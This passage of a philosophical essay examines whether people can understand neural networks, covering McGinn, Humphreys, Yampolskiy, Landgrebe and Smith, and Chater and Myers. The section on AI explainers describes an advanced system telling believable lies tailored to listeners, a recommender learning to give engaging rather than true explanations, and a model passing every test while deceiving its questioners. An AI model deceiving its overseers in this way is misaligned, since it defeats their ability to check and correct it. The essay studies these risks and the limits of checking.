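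McGinn's explanation of closure gives a reason to think it does not apply to neural networks. He held that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness does not fit this pattern. A network's computation fits the pattern well, because its elements are numbers and its developers chose the rules for combining them. A network may have too many elements for one person to follow, but that is a different problem from lacking the right kind of concept.

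Vlerick and Boudry's main objection is that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People may be unable to grasp a theory intuitively and still be able to state it, test it and use it. McGinn's evidence is that the problems feel baffling, which is relevant only to intuitive grasp. Quantum mechanics also baffles physicists, yet they use it to predict experimental results extremely accurately.

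Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture one, but its properties are easy to work out. Moving a square at right angles to its plane produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The tesseract has the corners of the cube's first and last positions, which makes 8 + 8 = 16 corners. It also has the cube's 12 edges in each position, plus one edge traced by each of the 8 moving corners, for a total of 12 + 12 + 8 = 32.

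This reply counters the idea that people must be able to picture a system before they can know about it, but it gives less reason to think that people will understand large networks. Developers already have an exact representation of a network in its file of weights, yet the file explains very little. Vlerick and Boudry would not count having the file as understanding, because they require a coherent web of claims about the subject. Somebody still has to find those claims for a large network.

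### What the user of a simulator understands

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who writes about computer simulations, calls a process essentially epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know every element of the process that matters for justifying a claim based on it. A person reading one step per second without sleep would need almost 32 years to read a simulation with a billion steps. Even if each step were trivial, the simulation could be essentially opaque to a person but not to a faster reader.

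Humphreys's standard is demanding because it requires a person to know every relevant element. Which elements are relevant depends on the claim. Someone might need millions of details to justify a forecast of everything a purchasing agent will buy, but to justify the claim that it will spend no more than $500, they need to know how the bank enforces that cap.

In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the more radical proposal that the mind literally extends beyond the skull and can include notebooks, maps and computer screens. On this view, a person and a simulator can together form the one mind that Love requires. Boudry and colleagues point out that such tools extend what people can work out, whether or not one accepts this theory. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, describes computer calculations as "externalized deductions", which people can use without keeping every step in short-term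 memory.

Even if a simulator counts as part of the mind, people who use the same one can understand different things. Suppose three people use the same simulator of the computer room, where the fans' gain is 0.2 and the thermostat's is 0.5. The first runs it once and sees that the temperature will settle. The second tries many values for the thermostat's gain and notices that the temperature settles whenever it is between 0.2 and 1. The third uses algebra to find out why, and learns that the thermostat's gain must be larger than the fans' gain and smaller than 1.

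Now someone installs more computers, which raises the fans' gain to 0.6. The first person can't predict what will happen without another run. The second expects the temperature to settle, because 0.5 is between 0.2 and 1. The third knows that 0.5 is now too low and correctly predicts that the excess will grow. According to the formula for λ, it will eventually grow by about 17 per cent a minute.

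So tools can give their users insight. The simulator showed the second person a useful pattern, and algebra gave the third a rule short enough to apply in their head. But someone can rely on a simulator for years without learning any such pattern or rule, and the first person's forecast was as accurate as the others' until the room changed.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, uses a different test of understanding, from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people really understand something only after they have taught it to a computer. By this test, the simulator's programmer understands the room, and someone who only reads the simulator's output may not. The test seems too easy to pass, though, because anyone who can program the eight cases of Rule 110 would count as understanding it, even if they could say nothing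 about what a row will look like after 1,000 steps.

Charlesworth also claims to show a limit on self-understanding. He argues that either no computer program can reproduce human thinking or people, both individually and in groups, have a blind spot about any program that does. Even if he is right, the limit concerns people's understanding of an accurate simulation of themselves, and would not stop them from understanding a trading program or a network that plays Sokoban.

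### Yampolskiy's case against explanation

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will never fully understand advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions no person could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

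His example is a program that uses 100 facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. Listing all 100 facts and the network's weights would tell the applicant little. Naming the two most important facts would be clearer but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision.

This treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose the program approves anyone who scores at least 0, the applicant scored −2, and every extra £1,000 of income would have added 0.5 to the score. "An extra £4,000 of income would have been enough" is exactly true and easy to understand, although it leaves out 99 facts. It would not show whether the program discriminates against a group of applicants, so whether it is a good explanation depends on what the applicant wants to know.

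Yampolskiy supports his first claim with a theorem about data compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten digits. If decisions were like typical strings, very few would have an explanation much shorter than a full record of the network.

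However, trained networks are not typical strings, as the repeated kernels of the Sokoban network show. The theorem does not establish how much regularity of this kind a more advanced system would have. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. That could be a real drawback, but he does not estimate how much worse the AI's decisions would be, and an overseer might accept slightly worse decisions that it could check.

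Sarkar makes a related argument from the limit on how much information people can take in. If an explanation contains ten facts, each fact has to stand for 100,000 weights in a model with a million, and for 100 million weights in a model with a billion. Explanations of larger models therefore have to leave out more. But Sarkar accepts that much of what they leave out may not matter for the question being asked.

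Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. He matches decisions to statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this matching may not preserve what the decisions mean, which is a serious weakness. If a program has stopped and printed "refuse", the record of its steps is a proof that it had to print "refuse" for that input, though the record may be far too long to read. Gödel's theorem is more relevant to open-ended questions, such as whether a program will ever refuse a qualified applicant.

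He also argues that people could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has a finite number of states and those minds would have more states than any person could represent. But understanding a system rarely involves listing its states. A calculator that multiplies 20-digit numbers accepts about 10⁴⁰ pairs, and a child who has learned long multiplication can work out what it will output for any of them.

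He also predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because no one has scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against each other and do not measure how hard an idea is. A theory that only a genius could invent may be easy to teach a century later.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is probably already true in a narrow sense. Nobody could follow every multiplication behind one answer from a large language model, so nobody can use a complete record of the computation as an explanation. This does not settle how many questions a partial explanation can answer.

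### What makes a network opaque

Philosophers distinguish between being unable to explain a network's outputs and being unable to explain how training produced its weights. To find out why people can't explain these things, someone can start with a simple model that people understand and add one property of neural networks at a time.

Several suspected causes of opacity do not make a system hard to understand by themselves. A parking charge that stops rising at a daily maximum is nonlinear, and drivers understand it easily. Body mass index combines two measurements into a quantity that nobody observes directly, much as a neuron inside a network combines its inputs, and it is also easy to follow. Size alone, however, can make a system opaque. A reader can easily understand three if-then rules for approving a loan but not a million nested ones, even though each rule is simple.

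The order of the training data can hide how a model came about, even if the model is tiny. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the training data. Training on 8 and then 4 leaves the weight at 4, while training on the same numbers in reverse leaves it at 5. The order matters because each example acts on a weight that earlier examples have already changed. Someone who has only the final weight can't work out which numbers the model was trained on, or in what order.

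The two problems have different remedies. To handle the system's size, researchers can build a smaller model or a summary that approximates its behavior, but shorter versions tend to be less faithful. To trace the effects of training, developers can record the starting weights and the order of the data. They could then rerun the training and test the effect of a change, but the record would be enormous and would also need summarizing.

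Even a small model's outputs can be opaque, and Rule 110 is an example. Repeating a few simple steps can make a small system hard to explain, and interacting feedback loops involve a lot of repetition.

Missing theory may be another cause. Faries and Raja argue in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts* that neural networks used as models of the brain seem like black boxes because the dominant theory in cognitive science has no good way to describe what they do. That theory explains thinking as computation on internal representations. Faries and Raja recommend a theory from ecological psychology instead. If they are right, this opacity is a tool gap. The test of their diagnosis is whether researchers who adopt the new theory can explain a network that they could not explain before.

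### When the explainer is opaque too

People may increasingly ask one AI system to explain another. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tell believable lies, adapted to what each listener knows and can understand. Sarkar suggests that a recommender might learn to give whatever explanations keep people using it. Training that rewards the explanations users respond to would be enough to cause this, even without any intention to deceive.

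People can safely use some explanations without understanding or trusting the explainer, because they can check them by other means. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has two replies at each of 11 turns, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines of play. A player can follow any one of them, and a short, well-understood program can check them all. The player then has an excellent reason to believe the sacrifice wins, without knowing how the chess program found it.

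Most explanations of AI behaviour are harder to check, because a claim such as "this model has no harmful plan" has no list of cases to go through. Checking a random sample of an explanation's steps can catch careless errors if there are many, but will probably miss a single well-placed lie. Suppose an explanation has 10,000 steps and a reader checks 100 of them. If 5 per cent are false, the reader has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one step is false, the chance is 1 per cent, even though that step could make the conclusion wrong.

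Using a second AI explainer to check the first helps only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly clears a dangerous model 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will do so 0.25 per cent of the time. If they learned the same blind spot from the same data, the joint rate could still be 5 per cent, and adding a third explainer from the same family would not lower it. The checks still need evidence that does not depend on the explainers, such as the results of interventions on the model.

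Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue more optimistically, in an article for Warwick Business School, that people already live with opaque minds. People decide whether to trust a colleague by asking for reasons, raising hypothetical cases, pointing out contradictions and seeing how the colleague responds over time. They do this without inspecting the roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons in the colleague's brain. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems in a similar way and continuing to question them after they are in use.

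One objection is that an AI's stated reasons may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Chater and Myers reply that people's reasons are often unreliable too. Decades of psychology experiments suggest that people commonly invent plausible explanations afterwards, because they have no conscious access to what drove their choices. Chater and Myers think human relations work anyway because people test one another's explanations rather than simply accepting them.

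The comparison is useful, but it leaves out some of the reasons people can trust each other. Chater and Myers acknowledge that people share a kind of brain, an evolutionary history and similar experiences, which makes others easier to predict. An accountant who lies can also lose their job and go to prison, and it is unclear what would deter a program in the same way. However, AI systems are easier to question in one respect. An examiner can restart a program from exactly the same state and change one word of the question, whereas a human witness remembers being asked before.

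Chater and Myers also warn that a capable system might pass every such test while deceiving the questioner. They therefore still see a need for research into what happens inside models, especially where safety is at stake. Interviews can also miss behavior that arises from feedback loops between systems. A truthful description of either bookseller's pricing rule alone would not have revealed that the two programs together would raise a book's price to $23 million.

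### Whether complex systems resist mathematics

Some writers attribute the limit to the world rather than to the human mind. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that machines will never match people's general intelligence because nobody can obtain adequate mathematical models of complex systems. These systems, which include organisms and natural environments, evolve, depend on context and never settle into a stable set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith contrast them with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

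A trained network is a logic system by this definition, because its equations and weights are in a file. Landgrebe and Smith agree that language models are perfectly computable, and regard them as partial models of something more complex. They say their argument is about whether people can obtain a model, not whether a computer could run it. People already have the model for an AI program, so the argument gives no reason to think that the program itself must remain unpredictable or unexplained. However, Rule 110 shows that having the equations does not make prediction easy.

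The argument has more force when the program acts in the world. Machine learning usually assumes that a system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith say that human environments break this assumption because they are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. When a process is non-ergodic, past data can be a poor guide to the future.

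They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a gambler who wins as often as they lose loses 10 per cent of their wealth every two rounds, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the typical gambler has about half a penny for each pound they started with, while the average is about £130 because a few gamblers have become enormously rich.

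This process is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe both outcomes. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably warn against generalizing from such a simple case to real complex systems, but the example does show that a non-ergodic process can still be described mathematically. The gamble is easy to analyze because its rules are known, whereas an open environment is difficult because people do not know all the rules or starting conditions. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that better measurement and theory could never supply enough of them for a particular purpose. They accept that partial and approximate models of complex systems exist, and the models used in weather forecasting are useful.

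An overseer may be able to estimate upper and lower limits on what will happen without a model of the whole environment. Suppose an agent mishandles 1 per cent of web pages of the kinds it was tested on, and 20 per cent of the pages it meets in use are of new kinds. Failures on the familiar 80 per cent then amount to 0.8 per cent of all pages. The agent could mishandle anywhere from none to all of the new pages, so its total failure rate is between 0.8 and 20.8 per cent.

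A larger working memory would not narrow this range, and neither would a perfect explanation of the network if nobody knew what the new pages contained. The agent's owner could narrow it by testing the agent on a sample of new pages. Alternatively, if the agent could reliably recognize unfamiliar pages, the owner could make it stop and leave them to a person. It would then hand over a fifth of the pages and fail on 0.8 per cent, whatever the new pages contained.
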